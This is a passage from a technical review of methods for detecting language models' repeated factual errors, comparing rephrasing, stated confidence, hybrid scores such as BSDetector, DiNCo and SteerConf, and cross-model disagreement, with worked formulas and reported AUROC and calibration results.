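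Kim and colleagues call an error a "confabulation" if the model is wrong under every condition, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. Kim and colleagues call errors that a new condition can correct "semantic illusions", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two" even though they know that it was Noah's ark.

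| Label | Answers across all the conditions | Share of wrong answers | Share with "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | The original is wrong, but at least one other is correct | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | All are wrong, and none expresses uncertainty | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | None is correct, and at least one expresses uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The 62 percent figure doesn't measure how often rephrasing exposes repeated errors, because the study doesn't report separate results for errors that are stable under resampling. A change in temperature or instruction also counts as a correction, so the figure includes errors that ordinary resampling would have revealed. A "confabulation" isn't necessarily a repeated error either, since the label also applies when a model names a different wrong metal each time.

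An error also counts as a semantic illusion if even one of hundreds of attempts produces a correct answer. The median share of variants that produced a correct answer was only 17 percent for Gemma and 13 percent for Llama. If each paraphrase independently had that chance, five paraphrases would produce at least one correct answer 61 percent of the time for Gemma and 50 percent for Llama. Ten would do so 84 and 75 percent of the time. A detector could do somewhat better, because it would also flag an error when a paraphrase produced a different wrong answer.

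The fall from 36 to 4 percent also rests on a lenient count, because a single expression of doubt under any condition moves an error out of the confabulation group. The shares depend on a specially constructed set of questions and on two fairly small models. Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting can't reach, since another paraphrase might still produce a correct answer. They found labels were fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

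### False alarms

Rephrasing is useful only if it disturbs false answers more often than true ones. Take the earlier invented model, with stable true answers to 60 percent of questions and stable false answers to 8 percent, so that 12 percent of its stable answers are wrong. Suppose that rephrasing changes half of the stable false answers and a tenth of the stable true ones. The error rate among the answers that remain is then

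$$\frac{8 \times 0.5}{8 \times 0.5 + 60 \times 0.9} = \frac{4}{58} \approx 7\%$$

and coverage falls from 68 to 58 percent. If rephrasing instead changed half of both kinds, the error rate would stay at 12 percent and coverage would fall to 34 percent.

Rephrasing a question can change a correct answer, for example because the model is sensitive to wording. Simhi and colleagues found such sensitivity, but their prompts added context, and paraphrases may change fewer correct answers. Kim and colleagues don't report how often rewrites change them.

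The rewrite may also change the question. For example, "Which metal do engineers most often choose to save weight?" is a loose paraphrase of the question about structural metals, and aluminum is a reasonable answer to it. A model that answers magnesium to the original and aluminum to the rewrite has made no mistake, yet its answers disagree. If 5 percent of rewrites change the correct answer, a set of ten independent rewrites has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one that does.

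SAC3's filter should remove some of these rewrites, but it relies on a language model that may miss the same distinction as the model that wrote them. The filter also adds model calls. With ten rewrites, SAC3 needs 31 calls: one to write them, ten to check them, ten to answer them and ten to compare the results. Both Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from about the first five rewrites, and stopping there would roughly halve the number of calls.

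Rephrasing has no clear advantage over resampling on ordinary mixtures of errors. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, SPUQ had an average AUROC of 77.6 percent on open-ended questions and Inverse-Entropy had 75.6 percent, while the methods that only resample ranged from 76.1 to 78.3 percent. Inverse-Entropy estimates uncertainty from how the similarities among rewrites correspond to the similarities among their answers. The versions of SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy that Wang and Zhang describe compare texts by their embeddings, and might have done better with an entailment model.

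These averages could still hide a gain on repeated errors. If a fifth of the errors are repeated, a rephrasing method with an AUROC of 0.60 on repeated errors and 0.85 on the rest would average 0.80. Semantic entropy would also average 0.80 on such a mixture, but the rephrasing method would be the better choice for someone worried about repeated errors.

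## Does the model's stated confidence expose a repeated error?

A model that answers "aluminum" in every sample may still report less confidence in that answer than in a correct one. If it reports 60 percent confidence in aluminum and 99 percent in "iron" as the metal with the symbol Fe, a program can tell the two answers apart even though they have the same agreement score. Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, requires only text and also works on models such as GPT-6 Astra that don't accept a custom temperature.

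### How to ask for it

The table shows the main ways to elicit stated confidence, with invented replies to the question about structural metals.

| Form | Possible reply | Score for aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Aluminum, confidence 90% | 0.9 |
| Several candidates | Aluminum 0.9, magnesium 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A distribution | Aluminum 0.6, magnesium 0.2, titanium 0.1, none of the above 0.1 | 0.6 |
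| Hedging words | "I am not very sure, but I think it is aluminum" | 0.3 |
| A separate question | "Not sure", when asked whether aluminum is correct | 0.5 |

Most of these forms go back to two papers. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) had models state a score between 0 and 100 for a given question and answer. Wang and Zhang also credit it with the forms that use several candidates and hedging words. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) asked models for a chain of reasoning, then an answer and a number. Both papers found that models tend to be overconfident.

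The numbers for several candidates need not sum to one. In Wang and Zhang's example, three candidates get 0.70, 0.30 and 0.20. The distribution form, "verbalized probability distribution" (VPD), does require a sum of one. Its "none of the above" option lets the model assign some probability to an answer it has not listed.

When a model expresses confidence in words, a program has to convert phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers. The designer can assign a value to each phrase, learn the values from graded answers, or have another language model interpret the phrase in context. When the model is asked separately whether its answer is true, a user who sees only text has to rely on its written verdict instead of the token probabilities of "True" and "False".

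### One reply compared with five

Wang and Zhang tested the first four forms on the same three open-ended datasets and four models used to test the sampling methods. In their version of the first form, they asked the model to reason before giving the number, and in the second, they asked for two candidates. All values are averages in percent.

| Form | AUROC, one reply | AUROC, five replies | ECE, one reply | ECE, five replies |
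|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 72.2 | 80.8 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Two candidates | 74.6 | 82.0 | 21.0 | 11.9 |
| Distribution | 77.1 | 82.5 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Hedging words | 69.8 | 79.0 | 25.4 | 14.6 |

With one reply, the distribution form performs about as well as semantic entropy with five samples, which averaged 76.1. With five replies, every form beats every method that only resamples, the best of which averaged 78.3.

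To combine five replies, Wang and Zhang grouped the answers by meaning, averaged the confidence for each group and chose the group with the highest average. They note that even a few inconsistent replies can noticeably lower the combined score, so the score must reflect agreement as well as stated confidence. Repeating the same error doesn't lower the score, because the replies agree. If all five replies say aluminum with a confidence of 0.9, the combined score is 0.9, the same as for one reply.

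As with the sampling methods, these averages don't show how well stated confidence detects repeated errors, because Wang and Zhang did not separate those errors from others.

On GPT-5-mini, however, all four single-reply forms of stated confidence had higher AUROC than all nine methods that only resample, on TriviaQA (77.3 to 83.3, against 70.8 to 76.4) and HotpotQA (79.5 to 83.2, against 74.9 to 79.1). On TriviaQA, the order was reversed for both Qwen models. One would expect this pattern if GPT-5-mini's remaining errors were mostly repeated ones and its stated confidence caught some of them. But GPT-5-mini's varied phrasing could also explain the pattern, since it would affect comparisons between samples but not a stated number. GPT-5-mini also got only about 60 of the 500 TriviaQA questions wrong, so its AUROC there is a rough estimate.

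The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, shows a similar pattern. Stated confidence from one reply had an AUROC of 74.6 to 80.0, compared with 69.2 for semantic entropy. The highest average, 85.8, came from T3, a method that has the model write an argument for each option before it assigns any probabilities. For the question about metals, the model would have to argue for magnesium and might mention its density. But multiple choice includes the true answer among the options, whereas in an open question a model that always says aluminum may never mention magnesium.

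### Why it helps to compare candidates

A model that has little information about a claim can become more confident in it because the claim appears in the prompt. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls this suggestibility. In its example, a model that doesn't know when Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60 percent to 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60 percent to 1990. Either number looks reasonable alone, but the two claims can't both be true, so a total of 120 percent shows that the model is overconfident.

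In a test of this idea, Qwen3-8B produced ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model was then asked about each candidate separately, and its confidence scores were added up, with adjustments for candidates that overlapped. A coherent model's total should not exceed 1. The total was higher on average for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right, but it also exceeded 1 for many correct answers.

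Asking for several candidates in one reply takes less compute to make this comparison, since the model has to state its confidence in magnesium alongside its confidence in aluminum. The "none of the above" option helps when none of the candidates is likely to be right. Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and asking it for a distribution over candidates instead of a single number lowered its calibration error there from 64 to 20 percent.

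When a prompt asks for all the numbers together, the model can make them sum to one by simple arithmetic. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore prefer to ask for each number separately, so that the model can't adjust one to fit the others.

Neither approach helps if the model has firmly learned the wrong fact. It will then give aluminum a high number and magnesium a low one, just as it would if aluminum were correct. Wang and Stengel-Eskin acknowledge that they would expect similar totals for right and wrong answers if the wrong ones came from misconceptions. The totals were higher for wrong answers, which suggests that many of Qwen3-8B's errors did not come from misconceptions, but doesn't show how many.

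### BSDetector and the weight of agreement

Hybrid methods combine a model's stated confidence with agreement between its samples. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, Chen and Mueller (2023) present one called BSDetector, which they designed partly to address repeated errors. They point out that a model may consistently produce the same nonsensical answer, which agreement between samples can't reveal, and argue that the model might find the flaw if asked to reconsider.

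BSDetector first gets an answer at temperature 0, then draws five samples at temperature 1 with a prompt that asks for step-by-step analysis. It scores each sample's similarity to the original answer, giving a weight of 0.8 to an entailment model's estimate that the two do not contradict each other and 0.2 to whether their wording matches exactly. The agreement score *O* is the average similarity over the five samples.

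The model then answers two follow-up questions. The first asks whether the proposed answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the second asks whether the model is really sure and has it choose again. "Correct" counts as 1, "incorrect" as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5, and the average is the self-reflection score *S*. Chen and Mueller chose these categories because models asked for a number from 0 to 100 tended to give more than 90 every time. The final confidence is

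$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

(One sentence in the paper implies that the 0.7 applies to self-reflection, but the formula gives it to agreement, as does Wang and Zhang's description.)

The next table applies the formula to five invented cases. In each case, the samples that agree with the original answer use exactly the same words, and the others fully contradict it.

| Answer | Samples that agree | Model's two verdicts | *O* | *S* | Confidence |
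|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron (true) | 5 of 5 | Correct, correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Aluminum (false) | 5 of 5 | Correct, correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Aluminum (false) | 5 of 5 | Incorrect, incorrect | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Magnesium (true) | 3 of 5 | Correct, correct | 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Magnesium (true) | 2 of 5 | Correct, correct | 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 |

Self-reflection can separate iron from aluminum, which agreement alone can't do. But its effect is limited, because a unanimous false answer still scores 0.70 after the model has twice called it incorrect. That is nearly as high as a true answer that three of five samples repeat, and higher than one that only two repeat. (If the samples say "It is aluminum" where the original answer was just "Aluminum", they lose the points for exact wording and the minimum falls to 0.56.)

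Putting less weight on agreement would give more to the model's own verdict, which is often unreliable on factual questions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, self-reflection alone had an AUROC of 0.83 and 0.84 on two sets of school mathematics problems, but only 0.66 on TriviaQA and 0.51 on common-sense questions. This is probably because a model can check arithmetic by redoing the steps but has to check a remembered fact against the same memory. BSDetector as a whole reached 0.82 on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and newer models may be better at finding their own factual errors.

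In Wang and Zhang's comparison, BSDetector had an average AUROC of 77.6. SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples without self-reflection and averaged 78.3, so asking the model to reconsider did not improve the average. Results varied, however. With GPT-5-mini, for example, BSDetector scored higher on HotpotQA (82.6 compared with 79.1) but lower on TriviaQA (70.8 compared with 72.4).

### DiNCo and rival answers

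Wang and Stengel-Eskin turned their idea about suggestibility into a method called DiNCo, short for "distractor-normalized coherence". The distractors are rival answers that the model itself produces. A user with only text access has the model list them, then asks for a stated confidence in each one separately. If *f*(*c*) is the confidence in answer *c*, the normalized confidence in the main answer *c*<sub>0</sub> is

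$$C_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

An entailment model supplies the two weights. The first splits weight among duplicate rivals, so "titanium" and "titanium metal" together count once. The second is the probability that a rival contradicts the main answer, so "an aluminum alloy" adds little to the total. Without the two weights, DiNCo's AUROC for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

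Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.9 in aluminum, 0.8 in magnesium and 0.1 in titanium, and all the weights are 1. The normalized confidence in aluminum is then

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1} = 0.5$$

This large reduction is useful because the model's high confidence in magnesium shows that its 0.9 for aluminum meant little. But DiNCo then averages the normalized confidence with the share of samples that match the answer. If all the samples say aluminum, that share is 1 and the final score is 0.75. A unanimous answer always scores at least 0.5, however unsure the model seems when asked about rival answers.

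The reduction also disappears if the model states high confidence in one answer and little in the others. With 0.95 for aluminum, 0.05 for magnesium and 0 for titanium, the total is 1, so the normalized confidence stays at 0.95 and the final score is 0.975. A correct answer with the same numbers would get the same score. If the model leaves magnesium off the list in the first example, the normalized confidence is 0.9 divided by 1, and the final score is 0.95.

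DiNCo works best with access to token probabilities, which make plausible rival answers easier to find and confidence scores more fine-grained. With them, it had an AUROC of 0.88 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, compared with 0.79 for agreement at a similar number of model calls. Agreement still scored lower even with 100 samples. This is good evidence that the model's judgments of rival answers contain information that its samples lack.

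The text-only version was much less successful. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested it on 914 questions from SimpleQA. They had drawn 1,000 but dropped 86 for both models because Gemini returned errors on them.

| Model | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, text-only DiNCo | ECE, agreement | ECE, text-only DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.750 | 0.605 | 0.220 | 0.161 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.748 | 0.697 | 0.170 | 0.079 |

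Calibration improved, but the score became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, especially for GPT-4.1. On these questions, someone who wants to withhold the least reliable answers would do better with agreement alone. The normalized confidence by itself had an AUROC of only about 0.60 on both models, and giving it half the weight weakened a better score.

Wang and Zhang report a much better average for DiNCo, 81.7, without token probabilities. They used different datasets and a different version of the method, which asked for five candidates and their confidence scores in one reply. This version is closer to the several-candidates form, so the result is evidence for combining such a comparison with agreement. It provides little evidence about whether asking separate questions corrects for suggestibility.

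### SteerConf and pressure on the stated number

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, ask the same question with five prompts, which range from "very cautious" to "very confident". The very cautious prompt tells the model to assign low confidence to most of its answers. The final score multiplies the average confidence μ by the share of prompts that produce the most common answer and by a measure of how steady the confidence is:

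$$C = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the five confidence scores.

For a repeated error, κ<sub>ans</sub> is 1, so the score depends only on the stated confidences. Suppose that as the prompts go from cautious to confident, the model states confidences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 for aluminum, and 0.85, 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1 for iron. Aluminum then scores 0.66 and iron 0.89. Unlike BSDetector and DiNCo, SteerConf has no minimum score for a unanimous answer, so it could flag such an answer if the stated confidence drops far enough under the cautious prompts. But this works only if those prompts lower confidence more for false answers than for true ones.

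Some evidence suggests that stated confidence can expose a repeated error. When GPT-3.5 claimed 100 percent confidence on a counting task, it was right only about half the time under the ordinary prompt, but about 90 percent of the time under the very cautious prompt. However, the model could check its work on this task, and the result doesn't separate repeated errors from other errors.

SteerConf had the highest average AUROC on open-ended questions in Wang and Zhang's comparison, about 82.6. Five replies in the distribution form scored nearly the same, 82.5, so SteerConf's more complicated formula has no clear advantage. SteerConf's calibration also depends on how strongly a model reacts to the prompts. GPT-5-mini answered about 96 percent of the CoQA questions correctly under SteerConf, but its calibration error was 44 percent, probably because the cautious prompt lowered its stated confidence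 far too much.

### Can a model find its own false belief?

One objection to all these methods is that the model judges its answer with the same weights that produced it. If training has wrongly taught it that aluminum is the lightest structural metal, it should call "aluminum" correct for the same reason it gave that answer. Wang and Zhang point out that its stated confidence may also reflect a learned way of speaking more than the evidence for the answer.

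A model doesn't always give its highest confidence to the answer it is most likely to write. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test of 1,000 questions, the candidate that Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be correct on only 592. A model that tends to write "aluminum" can therefore still rate "magnesium" higher. But many of the 408 mismatches probably came from questions where the model had no clear favourite, so mismatches could be much rarer among repeated errors.

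Tan and colleagues provide the closest direct evidence. They measured a self-evaluation score, which averaged 0.66 on repeated errors. That score used token probabilities, and a text-only verdict with two or three options would probably rank answers less well. So self-judgment helps somewhat with repeated errors, but much less than the averages for all errors suggest.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (ICML 2026) found that ten models varied substantially in how far they agreed with their own evaluations across 491 concepts. The models that agreed more with their own evaluations were also more prone to repeat systematic medical mistakes.

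This doesn't contradict the results for the hybrids, because the medical study compared models, whereas AUROC compares answers from one model. A model's answers that pass its own check can be more accurate than those that fail, even if models that pass more of their own answers also make more mistakes. The hybrids' results are stronger evidence about ordinary errors, since they cover thousands of graded answers. But they don't isolate repeated errors, which are closer to what the medical study tested.

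High agreement between a model's answers and its evaluations does limit how much a self-check can add. If a model always calls its own answer correct, *S* is 1 for every question, and BSDetector ranks answers exactly as agreement would. The invented model from earlier, with stable true answers to 60 percent of questions and stable false answers to 8 percent, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in a self-check it approves 98 percent of the stable true answers and half of the stable false ones. The error rate among the approved answers is then

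$$\frac{8 \times 0.5}{8 \times 0.5 + 60 \times 0.98} = \frac{4}{62.8} \approx 6\%$$

compared with 12 percent without the check. If it instead approves every true answer and 95 percent of the false ones, it agrees with itself on 99 percent of its stable answers, up from 92 percent, but the error rate falls only to 11 percent.

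## Does a second model catch what the first one repeats?

A second model has different weights and often different training data, so it may not make a mistake that the target repeats in every sample. If the target always answers "aluminum" and another model answers "magnesium", at least one of them is wrong, and a program can detect this from the text alone.

Checking against a second model fails when that model repeats the same error. To count how often this happens, Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-7B makes a repeated error (4,638 from TriviaQA and 952 from SciQ) and checked whether five other models also made a repeated error with the same meaning.

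| Second model | Same repeated error, TriviaQA | Same repeated error, SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 16% |

The overlap ranges from 5.4 to 28.7 percent, so on most of these questions a second model would give a different answer at least some of the time. But the counts understate how often two models agree on a false answer. A second model that says aluminum in 14 of 15 samples doesn't count as repeating the error, although a program that drew only one or two of its answers would probably get the same false answer. The figures for the 3B models are also low partly because such small models make few repeated errors.

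### A probe that reads both models

Tan and colleagues used this result to improve the internal probe, the small network that predicts errors from a model's internal states. Their cross-model probe also passes the question and the target's answer through a second model, the verifier, and trains another small network on the verifier's internal states. If *h*<sub>M</sub> and *h*<sub>V</sub> are the internal states of the target and the verifier, the error score is

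$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\,\text{Probe}_M(h_M) + \lambda\,\text{Probe}_V(h_V)$$

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on separate validation data.

Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different ones. It also helped slightly with other errors in 15 of 16 comparisons.

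Larger verifiers helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.87 to 0.94 with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier and to 0.95 with Llama-3.1-70B, but barely changed with the 3B models. Some of this gain probably comes from the larger models' greater knowledge, not just from their different mistakes. Overlap in repeated errors alone doesn't explain the results, because Llama-3.2-3B shared more of these errors with the target than Qwen2.5-3B did but was still the better verifier.

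The full version needs the target's internal states, so it is not a black-box method. With λ set to 1, it would need only the target's text and a verifier whose weights the user can run. This might work with a large verifier, since larger verifiers did best at higher values of λ. With Qwen2.5-3B as the verifier, however, the combination beat the ordinary probe only up to a λ of about 0.6.

### Measuring disagreement from text

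Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare only the models' answers. They draw *n* samples from the target, *r*′<sub>1</sub> to *r*′<sub>n</sub>, and *n* samples from each of *m* models, and measure the similarity *s* between pairs of answers:

$$AU = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r'_k, r'_j)$$

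$$TU = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r'_k, r^{(i)}_j), \qquad EU = TU - AU$$

AU, the "aleatoric" uncertainty, is the variation among the target's own answers and works like the degree measure of Lin and colleagues. EU, the "epistemic" uncertainty, is the extra disagreement between the target and the other models. It is calculated by subtracting AU from the average distance between the target's answers and the other models' answers. The total, TU, is the sum of AU and EU, so it equals that average distance.

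Suppose the target always says aluminum, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.2 to those of the other models. Then AU is 1 − 1 = 0, TU is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and EU is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The next table compares this with other invented cases, where two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same metal and 0 otherwise.

| Target's answers | Other models' answers | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
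| Always aluminum (false) | Aluminum 20% of the time | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always aluminum (false) | Always aluminum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always iron (true) | Always iron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always magnesium (true) | Magnesium 20% of the time | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Magnesium 60%, aluminum 40% | Always magnesium | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

Unlike agreement within one model, the total can give a repeated error a high uncertainty score. But if all the models make the same error, that error scores the same as a true answer. And if the other models are wrong, a true answer can get as high an uncertainty score as a false one.

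EU is a poor score by itself. When the target model's answers are split between magnesium and aluminum and the other models always answer magnesium, EU is negative, even though the target is wrong 40 percent of the time.

In theory, EU measures how far the target is from an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution. Nobody has such a model, so Hamidieh and colleagues assume that the average over many plausible models approximates it. They try to justify this by choosing models of similar size and ability from different companies. The assumption fails when most of the models have learned the same misconception.

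### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on ten tasks, using each model in turn as the target. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared AU from ten samples of the target with TU from two samples of each of the five models.

The total of ten implies that the target was one of the five, so TU also compared the target's answers with each other. In the aluminum example, the average similarity would then be (1 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = 0.36, and TU would be 0.64 instead of 0.8.

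This table gives the average AUROC over the five targets. The last column shows how many of the 500 answers per task were wrong, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Task | AU, one model | TU, five models | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 | 183 |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 23 |
| WMT16 (German–English translation) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 28 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 385 |
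| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.73 | 251 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 208 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 238 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 236 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 315 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 129 |

(The translation figures are averages of the results for each model. Another table in the paper gives much lower averages, 0.32 and 0.38, that conflict with them.)

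TU did better on average in every task and in 42 of the 50 combinations of model and task. The evidence is strongest for HotpotQA, because the large gains on CoQA and translation depend on fewer than 30 wrong answers each. The gain was smallest on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers, but it could also be because the models share the misconceptions that the questions invite.

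The main results use embeddings to measure similarity. Using an entailment model instead on TriviaQA left the average for AU at 0.77 but raised the average for TU from 0.82 to 0.86, so the main results may understate what a second model can add.

On SimpleQA, TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both starting scores are low, and agreement between samples reached 0.75 for GPT-4.1 in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test on the same benchmark. A better measure of agreement might therefore have achieved some of the gain without a second model.

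In a separate TriviaQA test, 20 samples from the target gave an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for a single sample from each of the five models. The 0.89 is oddly higher than the 0.82 in the main results, but the large advantage over 20 samples fits the argument that resampling can't expose an error the target always makes. Comparing single samples across models is also convenient for models such as GPT-6 Astra, because it doesn't require the target's answers to vary.

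The practical effect was modest when the system withheld only a few answers. When it withheld the most uncertain fifth, accuracy on HotpotQA was 69.2 percent using TU and 66.2 percent using AU. On TruthfulQA, TU did worse, at 73.0 percent compared with 75.0 percent for AU.

None of these averages isolates repeated errors. The closest evidence comes from the 5 percent of answers with the lowest AU, where the target's samples agreed most. Wrong answers in this group had significantly higher EU than correct ones, so the other models tended to disagree with the target's most consistent mistakes.

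### Which answers should the second model check?

Consulting a second model can be expensive. If the target has 7 billion parameters and the verifier has 70 billion, Xue and colleagues estimate that checking every answer adds ten times the computation of resampling the target. They therefore propose a method with two stages:

1. Draw ten samples from the target and calculate the average distance between them. Accept the answer if the distance is below a lower threshold, and reject it if the distance is above an upper one.
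2. If the distance falls between the thresholds, draw ten samples from the verifier. Accept the answer if the average distance between the two models' samples is low enough.

Xue and colleagues reason that very high or very low self-agreement is usually enough to judge an answer, so the verifier should handle the cases in between. Hamidieh and colleagues dispute this. They divided answers into three groups by AU and found that EU separated right from wrong answers best in the group with the lowest AU, where Xue and colleagues would be least likely to consult the verifier.

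In Xue and colleagues' example, Llama-3-70B wrongly credited a song to Elkie Brooks, and the average distance between its samples was 0.183. The verifier, Mixtral-8x7B, named the correct singer, Chris Rea, all ten times. The distance between the two models was 0.922, so the verifier would have exposed the error. But with a lower threshold of 0.2, the system would have accepted the answer without querying the verifier. An error that appears in every sample has a distance near 0, so it would be accepted under almost any threshold.

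The amount of checking needed also suggests that checking only the middle group is not enough. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, checking 40 to 49 percent of the questions gave 70 percent of the full gain in AUROC, but getting 95 percent of the gain required checking 72 to 87 percent of the questions. The full gain was between 0.07 and 0.10.

The two positions are easier to reconcile when we consider what the system does with answers that vary. On 100 questions, the invented model from earlier gives 60 stable true answers, 8 stable false ones and 32 that vary, half of them wrong. A varying answer therefore has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 12 percent for a stable one. If the system has to judge all 100 answers with few checks, Xue and colleagues' choice is sensible. But if it already withholds every answer that varies, its only remaining errors are the 8 repeated ones,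 and it can find them only by checking stable answers.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The main objection to using a second model is that different models often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers to multiple-choice tests were systematically correlated across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two large leaderboards by counting how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly.

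| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when the researchers controlled for these factors. A user who chooses the two best models from different companies may therefore get less independent evidence than expected.

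The 60 percent agreement rate doesn't contradict the much lower overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model is wrong on half of the questions where the target repeats an error, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, it shares 30 percent of the target's repeated errors. That is just above the highest figure Tan and colleagues found. Multiple-choice questions also increase agreement by limiting the possible wrong answers.

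Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in another way. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

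Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree on the right option 64 percent of the time and on the same wrong one 1.3 percent of the time, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.653. If they actually agree 85 percent of the time, CAPA is 0.57. A value of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option instead of only its choice.)

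Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

They also had models judge whether free-text answers were correct, without a reference answer. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. So a second model asked "Is aluminum correct?" will probably approve the answer if it has also learned that aluminum is lightest.

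Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and calculated the effective number of independent votes among *k* models from the average correlation φ̄ between their errors:

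$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. These items have less definite answers than a question about metals, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. His results are therefore better evidence of correlated errors than of how often models are wrong when they all agree on a factual answer.

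Shared errors are probably most common where a misconception is widespread. If the target learned to answer "aluminum" from web articles, other models trained on the same articles could give the same answer. Tan and colleagues' overlap counts are averages over many questions and don't show whether this particular error is shared.

### When the target is right and the second model is wrong

A second model can also flag a correct answer as wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out that a model that judges others by its own answers will reject a correct answer whenever its own is wrong. It therefore underestimates models more accurate than itself.

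Hamidieh and colleagues' results include some likely examples. Llama was the most accurate of their five models on GSM8K, with 69 percent correct, while Mistral and Gemma were below 40 percent. Comparing Llama's answers with the other models' answers lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. On XSum, Qwen got 48 percent correct, and no other model got more than 20 percent. EU alone ranked Qwen's answers much worse than chance (AUROC 0.31), probably because the other models disagreed with many of its correct summaries.

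Two correct summaries can also differ because they include different details. Across the tasks, EU worked best where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly, and worst where they tended to answer different ones correctly. Disagreement is most informative when a task has one right answer and the models usually find it.

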